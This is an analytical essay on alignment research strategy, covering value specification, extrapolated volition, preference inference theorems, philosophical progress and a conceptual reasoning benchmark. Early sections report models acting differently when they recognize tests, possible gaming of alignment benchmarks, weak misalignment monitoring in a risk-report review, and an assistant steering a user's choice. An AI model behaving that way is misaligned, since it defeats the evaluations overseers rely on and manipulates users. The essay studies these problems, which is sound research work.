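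The correlations are limited evidence. The companies with the most capable models may also have put the most work into alignment, in which case the effects of alignment training would be mistaken for effects of capability. The models are also several generations old. Sycophancy rose with capability among the models of 2024 but fell between two of Anthropic's models in 2026. Chen and colleagues later separated progress in alignment from progress in capability by keeping the model the same size, but researchers have to design a test for that purpose because they can't separate the two using only a chart of scores from successive models.

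### When low risk says little about alignment

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when tempted with a forbidden shortcut. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

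The same problem came up on a larger scale in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably have no strong abilities they are hiding, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment pervading a model's behavior unnoticed is very unlikely. For the last claim, the company drew on its experience with earlier models, training processes it had deliberately designed to go wrong, how it had trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It listed as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believed.

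In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) largely accepted Anthropic's conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

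A model that is unable to cause a catastrophe will have the same clean record as one that is unwilling to. If METR is right about why the risk was low, the absence of catastrophe so far hardly tests alignment research, and it will become less reassuring as capabilities grow. Tests of everyday failures still show real improvement, but those are not the failures that premise 4 would weight most heavily.

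Five years after making her case for experiments on existing models, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

### Does following intentions require values?

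Better tests would help with most of these problems. A more conceptual objection is that narrow alignment isn't a separate task, because a system can't follow people's intentions well without knowing what they value. Gabriel supports closing the gap between instructions and intentions but doubts that this is enough. To understand what people mean, an AI may need to understand the culture and institutions that give their words meaning. Some requests, such as "do what is best for everyone", refer directly to values. A system that acts faster than people can direct it will also need sound defaults for situations no one mentioned.

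This shows that an AI may have to *understand* values, but not that it has to be committed to them. A hotel concierge can book a table at a steakhouse for a guest while believing that eating meat is wrong. Models may also gain this understanding with little extra work. In the results from Ren and colleagues, more capable models were better at recognizing moral considerations, though they were not less sycophantic. If that pattern holds, researchers doing narrow alignment work can use a model's knowledge of human values without first settling which values are right.

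One reader of Herd's essay thought that understanding wouldn't be enough. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but the reader compared these refusals to a reflex that people keep finding ways around. As AI becomes more capable, the number of ways to ask for something harmful will grow beyond any list of forbidden actions. The reader concluded that a model will have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires values. Herd agreed that developers might combine values with instruction following, and that values might come to dominate. He had assumed developers would give instructions priority so that they could still correct the system.

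Mixing goals makes an AI harder to test. Herd expects unpredictable results partly because a system with memory can think about what its conflicting goals mean and remember its conclusions, which in effect changes what it is aligned to. A test score from the week of its release might then be a poor guide to its behavior a year later. He thinks an alternative by Max Harms, which would make accepting correction the AI's only goal, is probably a better target and would avoid this problem. Neither that alternative nor a perfect score on instruction following would help when a person gives a foolish or malicious order, because the system would be doing exactly what it was told.

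The objection also applies to the case for doing narrow research first, which may assume what Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem now and load in whatever values people choose later. He suspects that the technical methods will affect which values engineers can build in. Current systems often learn by maximizing a numerical reward, which resembles moral theories on which people should produce as much good as possible. It is less obvious how to use the same method for a theory based on rights, under which some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Gabriel made this conjecture in 2020, and a model that follows instructions can at least try to respect a rule stated in plain words. But if he is right, some choices in narrow research are also choices about values, made before anyone has debated them.

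### Manipulation, and whether rough concepts are enough

Asking the user is the natural remedy for an unclear request, but Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes a case where it can fail. Suppose a user asks a very capable assistant to help them decide whether to take a job in another city. The assistant can predict that the user will accept if it begins with the salary and decline if it begins with the friends they would leave behind. Everything it would say is true, and it has to begin somewhere. It could ask the user how to present the choice, but the wording of that question might determine the user's answer too.

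Whichever way the conversation goes, the user may be pleased with the decision and rate the assistant highly. User ratings can't reveal this kind of influence, because the assistant has influenced the person doing the rating. Carlsmith adds that some cases will be too complicated for people to understand, and others will leave no time to ask. He thinks people care deeply about the difference between manipulation and legitimate persuasion, and that it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs came to manipulate humanity systematically. But philosophers poorly understand where the line falls, apart from obvious cases such as brainwashing. An AI far better than any advertiser or parent at predicting people's reactions would constantly face unfamiliar cases.

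Carlsmith also explains why a system might be safe without a precise answer. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest when it matters, and so might an AI whose idea of honesty only roughly matches ours. The AI's concept only has to hold up under as much pressure as the AI will actually put on it. An AI that avoids lying, without trying to be as honest as it possibly can, has less reason to end up in strange cases where its concept and ours differ. Many borderline cases also matter less because they are borderline, while killing everyone, escaping from its developers' control or lying about its motives would be wrong on any reasonable reading of the AI's instructions.

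Rough concepts are also easier to test. Researchers could give an assistant a hidden stake in a user's choice, then check whether people who talk to it choose differently from people who read the same facts in random order. They could detect heavy steering this way without defining manipulation, but they would still need a definition for subtle cases. Carlsmith concedes that the cases where good philosophy matters most are often those where a slightly alien concept could go badly wrong.

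He suggests an order of work that mostly favors narrow research. Researchers would first build AIs that don't go rogue and can help with tasks that need no fine philosophical judgment, then use those AIs to work on the questions that do. Decisions about settling space, for example, might wait until the AIs can help. He worries that the problem of manipulation can't wait, because the AIs helping with the research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

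## Why value specification and extrapolated volition are hard to test

Someone who asks an AI to book a dentist's appointment can check the calendar afterwards, but nobody can check an AI's report of what humanity would want after a thousand years of reflection. According to premise 3 of the priority argument, ambitious research has no tests and therefore advances little. Defenders of this premise can admit that researchers quickly reject many bad proposals about values. Their best argument is that researchers can't rank the remaining proposals, so they can't improve them step by step.

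An argument in *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), with roots in Aristotle and Hume, helps explain why value specifications are hard to test. To learn, a system needs an error signal, which compares how it is doing with how it should be doing. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen because keeping the queen tends to win games. But nothing in its training could teach it whether winning was worth wanting. To correct a final value, one it holds for its own sake, a system would need a further standard, which would then be its real final value. Researchers comparing two specifications of human values have a similar problem, because they need a third standard to score them by.

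One reply is that a system can keep a fixed goal and learn what the goal involves. Petersen discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's goal is to realize whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The AI can improve its guesses by studying the writer, and anyone can check them by opening the envelope. Guesses about what people would value on reflection can't be checked this way, because nobody has written those values down.

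### Five obstacles

Extrapolated volition depends on what people would want under conditions they have never been in, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has a "little display" on the back of their neck that shows it. Researchers can check short extrapolations by telling people a fact and seeing whether they change their minds, but they can't give anyone a thousand years to think. Even a perfect simulation might not give a single answer, because a person's future wishes might depend on chance or contradict each other. For example, the person might be unhappy with a banana and indignant without one. Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop and call a programmer if it finds too much chance or contradiction. That would make some failures visible, but the AI wouldn't stop if its procedure gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

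People also disagree about which idealized person to consult. Suppose a woman gives away much of her income. After ten years as a hermit she would lose interest in strangers, and after ten years nursing in a refugee camp she would give even more. Both experiences would teach her things she doesn't know now. An experiment could show how each one changes her, but not which change is an improvement. We might let her idealized self decide, and Yudkowsky wants people's wishes about how they are extrapolated to shape the process. But he allows that different starting definitions may lead to different self-consistent endpoints.

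Her approval afterwards wouldn't show that the extrapolation was correct, because the process may have caused that approval. The hermit and the nurse could each sincerely report that the last ten years had helped them see more clearly. A doctor testing a blood pressure drug can rely on the gauge because the drug doesn't affect it, but researchers who test an extrapolation procedure by asking the person it has changed are relying on judgment that the procedure has altered.

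The outcomes that matter may also be centuries away. A rule for dividing up other star systems might seem wise for two hundred years before anyone discovered that it had locked in a terrible outcome.

If a very powerful AI acts on a mistaken specification, people may be unable to stop it and try another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends trying the idea with a very advanced AI only if its builders are "extremely confident" that they can align it on complicated targets. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should change its rules now or shut itself down if the extrapolation predicts that people will later be horrified. This safeguard helps with many mistakes, but it relies on the same extrapolation that may be at fault.

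### Impossible, not yet available, or slow

People who say that ambitious research has no feedback may mean any of three things, each with different implications for what researchers should do.

Feedback is impossible in principle when no observation could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. The choice between the hermit and the nurse is probably such a case, unless people first agree on what counts as an improvement. Without that agreement, researchers have to rely on argument or find a plan that works under either answer.

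Sometimes feedback is missing because nobody can yet make an observation that would help. With better models of people, researchers might predict how someone's views would change over a year of study, then check the predictions against people who spent a year studying. Small, reversible trials could stand in for some choices that happen only once. A town, for example, could try a new way of making decisions for five years before a country adopted it. If the main problem is that these tests don't exist yet, building them may be among the most useful ambitious alignment work.

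Feedback can be slow because researchers have to wait for the answer, as they often do to learn whether people come to regret a decision. A study that takes twenty years makes little progress in its first two, which counts against it under premise 4 if the answer would come too late. But if the answer could still arrive in time, the delay is a reason to start sooner. Premise 3 therefore most strongly supports postponing ambitious research where feedback is impossible or too slow to be useful.

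### Why behavior doesn't reveal values

Researchers can't avoid these disputes by inferring people's values only from what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this is impossible even for an AI that knows exactly how a person would act in every situation.

They describe a person with three objects. The policy, π, is everything the person would do. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person values. The planner, p, turns values into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they satisfy

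p(R) = π.

The AI observes only the behavior π and must infer both the planner p and the values R. For any R, some planner produces the observed behavior, such as one that ignores R and always outputs π.

Suppose someone offers Maya a cigarette after dinner every evening, and she can smoke it or decline.

| Account of Maya | Value of smoking | Value of declining | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
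| Rational smoker | 1 | −1 | Takes the option she values more | Smokes |
| Mistaken abstainer | −1 | 1 | Takes the option she values less | Smokes |

A helper who believes the first account will keep cigarettes in the house, and one who believes the second will throw them out. Watching more dinners won't show which helper is right. Asking Maya may not either, because her answers are also behavior. If she says she wishes she could quit, she may mean it, or she may be a contented smoker telling her guests what they want to hear.

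Every account of a person as a planner p acting on values R has an opposite, in which the values are −R and the planner −p treats each value as its negative. Both accounts give the same behavior.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity hardly favors Maya's real values over their opposites. Some absurd explanations are also very simple, such as one in which she values nothing except doing exactly what she does.

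The paper conjectures that a sensible account of people's wants and planning would be longer than an absurd one, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment it cites, irrelevant digits from people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If people's actions really do come from wants and imperfect planning, a sensible account might instead be the shortest. That would rule out the absurd accounts, but an account that gives people the opposite values would still be almost as simple.

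*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of physics that make exactly the same predictions. It points out that no data could ever distinguish them, but anyone who only wants predictions can use either. For an AI that wants to help Maya, the choice matters, because the two accounts of her call for opposite actions. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some set of values fits everything it knows and makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

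People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they do this using shared "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply, such as that a person who screams in pain wants the pain to stop. Seeing how someone reasons might also help. In the paper's poker example, Alice calls with a strong hand. She may want Bob's money and be judging her odds by her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and conclude from his confidence that his hand is better. Seeing her calculation would tell us which she wants, but only if we knew what its parts stood for.

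The theorem applies to a request to book a dentist's appointment as much as to questions about the far future. Narrow alignment researchers can usually ignore it because nearly everyone makes the same assumptions about such requests. People share fewer assumptions about harder questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the theorem supports premise 3 only to the extent that ambitious questions go beyond the assumptions people share.

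### When a means looks like an end

Anyone who trains an AI on people's choices has to assume something about how people choose. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. The learning algorithm treats that choice as a judgment only of what happens during each clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen afterward. A chess player may prefer a clip in which their side captures a queen because the capture will probably lead to a win, and the algorithm may learn that capturing queens is good in itself.

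*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and is only trying to stay healthy. The paper proves that when people compare single steps and look ahead in this way, the common method of learning from their choices can learn how promising each situation is instead of how good it is in itself. The learned values would then predict people's choices perfectly, so testing the AI on its predictions wouldn't reveal the mistake.

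A small confusion of this kind can be disastrous. In a version of the paper's three-state example with invented numbers, an AI waits about 100 steps for an opportunity, takes a preparatory step worth -1 to people, and then reaches a goal worth 1,000. Repeating this cycle gives people an average of about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the AI has learned to value the preparatory step at 50, one-twentieth of the value of the goal. By its own values, it gets 50 per step if it keeps repeating that step, but only about 10 per step if it repeats the full cycle. It therefore never reaches the goal, and people lose 1 per step, the worst possible result in this example.

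Marklund and colleagues describe something similar in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent that had to use a ladder to get a key climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because its learned reward was high for getting close to the key. They expect the problem to arise in realistic settings, but their proof that slight confusion is disastrous covers only their example. They also think their definition of confusion is probably too strict to hold exactly in practice.

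*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) offers a partial solution. Its algorithm separately learns what people value during a clip and how well they expect things to go afterwards, even if that expectation is wrong. In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, but one believed it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices, but the algorithm recovered their shared goal fairly accurately from about 15,000 comparisons. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because expectations about what came next canceled out.

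The solution still assumes, for example, that people's preferences fit a single reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider assumptions of this kind unavoidable. It can recover that function whether people judge only what happens in each clip or also imagine how the clip would continue. But it can go wrong if they judge each step against the best one available and are mistaken about how the world works. Such assumptions are harder to check for long-run values. People may value privacy or economic growth for its own sake or for what it brings, and their everyday choices seldom show which. Even if an AI learned exactly what people want now, it would still have to work out what they would want on reflection.

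### Four tests on a merchant from 1800

Suppose a Bristol merchant in 1800 sells sugar grown by enslaved people. He loves his children, pays his debts and regards slavery as an ordinary business. He has heard abolitionists speak and thinks they are naive. An extrapolation procedure would build a model of him and use it to predict what he would want given facts, arguments and plenty of time to think. Yudkowsky hoped extrapolation would reveal which practices later generations will find as horrifying as slavery, including some that seem harmless today.

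We could check whether the procedure converges by running it on the merchant, a woman enslaved on a Jamaican plantation and a Quaker abolitionist. A bad procedure could pass by ignoring all three and reporting a list of values that its designers wrote beforehand, while a good one could fail because the three might all reject slavery but never agree on whether the best life centers on God, family or independence. Convergence is more informative when we vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the merchant reads the same fifty books. If two orders lead him to different views on slavery, neither result deserves much trust. If his views match, we at least know that the reading order didn't decide them.

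To test stability, we could let the merchant's model reflect for another century and see whether its values change. A bad procedure might pass this test by convincing him early on that doubt is a sin, since he would then defend slavery forever. The test might also fail a good procedure that leads him to reject slavery after fifty years and only later to worry about children working in cotton mills, because it would count his progress as instability. Stability would be stronger evidence if able opponents spent the century trying to change his mind and he could state their arguments fairly. His view would then have survived the best objections they could find, although they might all have missed an important one.

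We can also compare the merchant's extrapolated values with moral change after 1800, but a bad procedure could pass this test and a good one could fail it. A procedure that only predicted which opinions would become popular would get slavery right, but if we ran it on someone in 1880, it might recommend the eugenics that many educated people supported a few decades later. A good procedure might conclude that people shouldn't kill animals for food, which we would mark as an error today, though our descendants might not. History also doesn't show what the merchant would have concluded on reflection, since revolts and votes in Parliament helped end slavery whether or not people like him changed their minds.

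This test is also easy to spoil. An AI trained on later books may repeat the answer from them, so researchers would have to train it only on texts from before 1800. They would also need to score it on moral changes they hadn't used to design the procedure, and history has few clearly separate examples. A pass under these conditions would still be impressive, because it would show that the procedure can start from the ideas of a period and reach a conclusion that the merchant rejected but later generations accepted.

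Finally, we could ask the people concerned whether they endorse the result. But the merchant will be pleased with a bad procedure that reports he wants what he already wants, and he may reject a good one that reports he would free the people who grow his sugar and give up his fortune. The enslaved woman would probably judge both reports differently, so the test's outcome depends on whose endorsement counts. The merchant's approval is better evidence if he gives it before the procedure changes him, when he understands the method but doesn't know what result it will give. It would show that he accepts the method for some reason other than liking the answer.

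Objections are also useful because they can expose gross mistakes. For example, Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces a man named Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Fred could object to this procedure without having a theory of values.

A bad procedure could pass all four tests if we asked for endorsement only at the end. Suppose it gives everyone the moral opinions of a typical educated person in 2026, along with deep contentment and a dislike of reconsidering. The merchant, the enslaved woman and the abolitionist would converge, remain stable, agree with later moral change and be glad of the result. We might catch the problem by running the procedure on educated people today. It would return their current opinions almost unchanged, and it would be hard to believe those opinions are nearly all correct when educated people in the past were so often confidently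 wrong.

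## Whether philosophy makes progress without experiments

Philosophers have argued about what is good and right for more than two thousand years, almost entirely without experiments. Premise 3 depends on the assumption that research done this way advances little. If philosophers have learned a good deal in that time, ambitious alignment research may be able to advance without tests, but if they have learned almost nothing, extra effort on values may be wasted. People who study the record disagree about how much philosophers have learned, partly because they mean different things by progress.

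### Four kinds of progress

Utilitarianism, for example, is the view that the right act is whichever one produces the most well-being. Philosophers would make progress if more of them came to agree on the truth about it, whether that meant accepting or rejecting it. They could also rule out bad versions. Many think the simplest version fails because it implies that a surgeon should secretly kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Philosophers could draw distinctions that earlier writers missed, such as the one between the total amount of well-being and the average per person. Or they could understand the view better by learning which other beliefs anyone who accepts it must give up.

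Someone choosing values for an AI would most like agreement on the truth. But it is also valuable to rule out disastrous specifications, even if several candidates remain, and to know what each one would imply in cases nobody has faced yet.

### How much philosophers agree

David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), accepts that philosophy has made all sorts of progress and asks why it hasn't made more. He measures progress by collective convergence to the truth, meaning that agreement on the correct answer grows over time, and compares philosophy with mathematics and the natural sciences. He argues that philosophers have converged much less than researchers in those fields on their big questions, such as whether we have free will or what the basic principles of morality are. He infers that philosophers have very probably converged less on correct answers too.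 That inference would fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, which he thinks unlikely.

His main evidence is a 2009 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, which put 30 questions to philosophers at 99 leading departments. Only one view, that there is an external world and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular view had less than 60%. PhilPapers ran a larger survey in 2020. These are the results for the two questions closest to value specification:

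| View | What it holds | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | There are objective moral facts | 56% | 62% |
| Moral anti-realism | There are none | 28% | 26% |
| Deontology | Some acts are wrong even when they do more good | 26% | 32% |
| Consequentialism | Only the outcomes of an act matter | 24% | 31% |
| Virtue ethics | Good character is the basis of right action | 18% | 37% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. The 2020 survey covered many more departments, left out people who skipped a question, and made it easier to endorse several views. When the organizers compared similar departments, neither question was among the ten with the largest shifts, and the largest shift was 7.5 percentage points. Philosophers who took both surveys moved about 4 points toward virtue ethics and about 4 away from consequentialism, but most views gained or lost less than 2 points.

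Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and a single survey can't show whether disagreement is shrinking. Chalmers would like to have the same survey from 1809 and 1909. Without those, he compares two lists of problems. The mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems.

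Chalmers finds more agreement on smaller claims, especially negative ones. His best-known example is that knowledge is more than justified true belief. If you read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right, your belief is true and justified, but you don't know the time. In 2020, 24% of those who answered a question about this still accepted or leaned toward the old definition. So even the standard example of progress, which philosophers often cite as settled, falls well short of the agreement that mathematicians reach.

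Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about the theories behind them. In 2020, 82% of those surveyed thought first-trimester abortion was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. This might mean that people can agree on how to act without agreeing on why, which would help anyone writing a specification. But philosophers also tend to share a political outlook, which could explain the agreement just as well.

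### Denials and defenses of progress

Eric Dietrich (2011) goes further than Chalmers and denies that philosophy makes any progress. In his thought experiment, Aristotle visits a modern university. The physics lectures bewilder him, but he can soon join in the philosophy seminars because he recognizes the debates as his own. Few philosophers agree with Dietrich. In the 2020 survey, 4% said philosophy had made no progress, 47% said a little and 42% said a lot, though philosophers have a stake in the answer.

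Daniel Stoljar replied in *Philosophical Progress* (2017) that philosophers have solved many earlier problems, and that we overlook this because we give new problems the old names. For example, Descartes thought matter could only fill space, push and be pushed, and doubted that a machine made of it could hold a conversation. Hardly anyone now shares that idea of matter, or his reason for doubting that a machine could talk. People still argue about "the mind-body problem", but they usually mean why brain activity comes with conscious experience.

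Chalmers tries to avoid this confusion by counting only questions that were already big at the start of the period. Whether that works depends on how finely we divide questions. Philosophers have answered Descartes if he was asking about matter as he understood it, but not if he was asking how minds fit into the physical world. For ambitious alignment, Stoljar's kind of progress is useful when the old problem was a mistake someone might have built into an AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the replacement problems will ever run out.

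At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that there was reason for hope about ethics in particular, because religious belief had long constrained moral reasoning and large numbers of people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He thought it was too early to say whether people would come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics. If he is right, the long history of moral philosophy contains much less relevant effort than it seems to, so its slow progress is weaker evidence for premise 3.

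*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that professional philosophers have greatly increased their output over the long term and adopted a scientific model of research, but still haven't converged on the big questions. This suggests that several doublings of effort produced little agreement, which is some evidence about tractability. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of progress. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton point out in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress* that whether philosophers have made progress is a separate question from whether we can tell that they have. A philosopher may have found the right theory of value decades ago and failed to persuade anyone, but an AI developer couldn't benefit from that discovery without some way to recognize it.

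### What takes the place of feedback in ethics

Without experiments, philosophers look for conflicts among their existing beliefs. John Rawls named the usual method *reflective equilibrium*. Philosophers start with general principles and judgments about particular cases. When these conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, and continue until the principles and judgments agree.

In Plato's *Republic*, a character suggests that justice means paying back what you owe. Socrates asks about a friend who lent you a weapon, has since lost his mind and now wants it back. Nearly everyone keeps the judgment that you shouldn't return it and changes the principle. Sometimes people revise the judgment instead. If a slave trader believes that nobody may sell his own children, and he can't find a relevant difference between them and the children he sells, he should give up his view of slavery.

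The method shows a reasoner that something is wrong, but not what. The slave trader could restore consistency by deciding that his own children are for sale too. People who start from different judgments may reach different but coherent equilibria, just as different extrapolation procedures may reach different endpoints. Defenders reply that we should also include everything we know about psychology, history and other subjects. This helps when a moral view depends on a factual mistake we can test, such as the belief that enslaved people feel less pain, but not when someone has the facts right and doesn't care.

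Counterexamples provide some outside check on a philosopher's reasoning, since people with different theories may agree about a case. But a philosopher can nearly always keep a theory by accepting an unwelcome conclusion or revising the theory. For example, a utilitarian can accept that a surgeon should kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, or can move to a version that evaluates general rules instead of single acts. Chalmers offers this as a partial explanation for the lack of convergence in philosophy. Scientists and mathematicians can argue from premises that almost nobody in their field would deny, while philosophical arguments for strong conclusions almost always include a premise that an opponent can reject without much embarrassment. Chalmers says the usual result is "sophisticated disagreement", in which crude versions of each view disappear and refined ones survive.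 He leaves open why philosophical questions are so hard to settle.

### A theorem about future populations

An impossibility theorem proves that several attractive claims can't all be true. This one comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. It descends from a paradox in Parfit's 1984 book, and Michael Huemer gave a version close to this one in 2008. Its claims are:

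- **Addition.** If we make everyone in a population better off and also add new people whose lives are worth living, the result is better.
- **Equality.** If two populations are the same size, and one has more total well-being and shares it equally while the other doesn't, the equal one is better.
- **Transitivity.** If Z is better than B, and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.
- **Quality.** A huge population whose lives are barely worth living is never better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful.

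Suppose a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life at 100 is wonderful and a life at 2 is barely worth living. Now compare three populations:

| Population | People and their well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 999,000 at 1 | 1,100,000 |
| Z | 1,000,000 people at 2 | 2,000,000 |

To get from A to B, we raise the well-being of the original thousand people from 100 to 101 and add 999,000 people with lives slightly worth living. B is better than A by Addition. B and Z both contain a million people, but Z has more total well-being, spread equally, so Z is better than B by Equality. It follows by transitivity that Z is better than A. A population of a million people with barely worthwhile lives is therefore better than one of a thousand people with wonderful lives, which contradicts Quality. Parfit called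 this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Starting with a happier population A doesn't avoid it, because we can always add a larger group in the move from A to B.

The theorem shows what rejecting each claim would involve, though not which claim is false. A utilitarian who maximizes total well-being gives up Quality and prefers Z. Someone who maximizes average well-being gives up Addition, because the average falls from 100 in A to 1.1 in B. But adding one person in agony, at −100, to population A lowers the average only to 99.8, while adding a thousand people with good lives at 50 lowers it to 75. Someone who maximizes the average would therefore rather add the person in agony. Giving up Equality means leaving 999,000 people with half of what they could have in order to keep a thousand at the top. Without Transitivity, we could say that Z is better than B, B is better than A, and A is better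 than Z, but then whichever of the three we choose, another is better.

Philosophers can change their minds when they see what they would have to give up to avoid a conclusion. In 2021, more than two dozen researchers in population ethics, who favored different theories, signed a statement saying that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Many philosophers had once treated that implication as a refutation. The statement didn't say that the conclusion is true, and some of the change may reflect fatigue after decades of failed attempts to avoid it.

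Philosophers can also use the theorem to get immediate feedback on new proposals. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill described a "saturation view", on which variety has value in itself and each further copy of a similar life adds less. He developed it partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and he said ChatGPT helped him formalize mathematics beyond his training. If the view avoids that conclusion, we know before reading the details that it must reject Addition, Equality or Transitivity. It seems most likely to reject Equality, since replacing a thousand excellent lives with more copies of a dull one could make the outcome worse. An AI developer can check a value specification in the same way, without building anything.

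Theorems about social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, work similarly. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while following unanimous preferences, ranking any two options using only how people rank those two, and not letting one person always decide. A developer who wants an AI to act on everyone's values could avoid this result by asking how strongly people prefer each option, but would then have to compare the strength of different people's preferences. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses voting to illustrate the limits of proof. Mathematics can show whether a set of conditions is inconsistent, but which conditions a voting rule should meet is a conceptual question that no accepted method can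 settle.

Mathematics has advanced enormously without experiments because mathematicians can check proofs. Lacking experiments is therefore not enough to make a field slow, and premise 3 is too broad if it relies on that alone. Ethics also lacks premises that everyone accepts. A computer could quickly verify the population theorem, but that wouldn't show whether to reject Quality or Addition, because the arguments against both are valid. Ambitious alignment researchers should therefore expect their most reliable progress where the people concerned already agree on the starting points, or where knowing what each option would sacrifice is enough to make a decision.

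### Scoring arguments instead of conclusions

Some researchers have tried to measure progress in conceptual reasoning without deciding who is right. Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of philosophical positions, each paired with critiques, and rated the critiques by hand. They think people can agree more easily on an argument's quality than on its conclusion, especially when they know which points the other side has already answered.

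One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Bertie ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to and all of her beliefs are true. A weak critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she thinks, and someone could accept it while rejecting every moral claim. A better critique targets the premise that all her beliefs are true, which implies that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. Three raters gave the weak critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 and the better one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the weak critique 0.9.

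To see how far such agreement extends, four to six people independently rated up to 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them in meetings. They agreed not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a measure where 0 is perfect agreement. Afterward they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. The final figures slightly overstate the raters' agreement, because each rater's own scores are part of the average. On one critique, the raters agreed about its strength despite holding opposite views of its conclusion. Most large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently. Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion, including one about how compelling an intuition was.

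In August 2026, the team combined a larger version of the dataset with two other tests. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the parts:

| Part of the index | What a model has to do | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated arguments | Rate 1,461 arguments as human experts did | 60% | 85 |
| Consistency | Give answers that fit together, across 567 checks | 20% | 100 |
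| Decision theory | Answer 407 multiple-choice questions | 20% | 100 |

In the consistency test, a researcher might ask one copy of a model how likely a claim is, and another copy how likely it is that this claim and a second one are both true. The probability that both are true can't be higher than the probability that the first is true. The decision theory questions are about situations such as dealing with a near copy of yourself, or with someone who can predict what you will do.

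A model that matched the human ratings perfectly would score 100 on the first part, but those ratings contain errors, so the team expects an ideal judge to score only about 85. That puts the ceiling for the whole index at (0.6 × 85) + (0.2 × 100) + (0.2 × 100), or about 91. As of August 10, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had scored 73.6 ± 2.1, and scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, and the team loosely expected that in about a year the rated arguments would no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The August figures predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models released that autumn.

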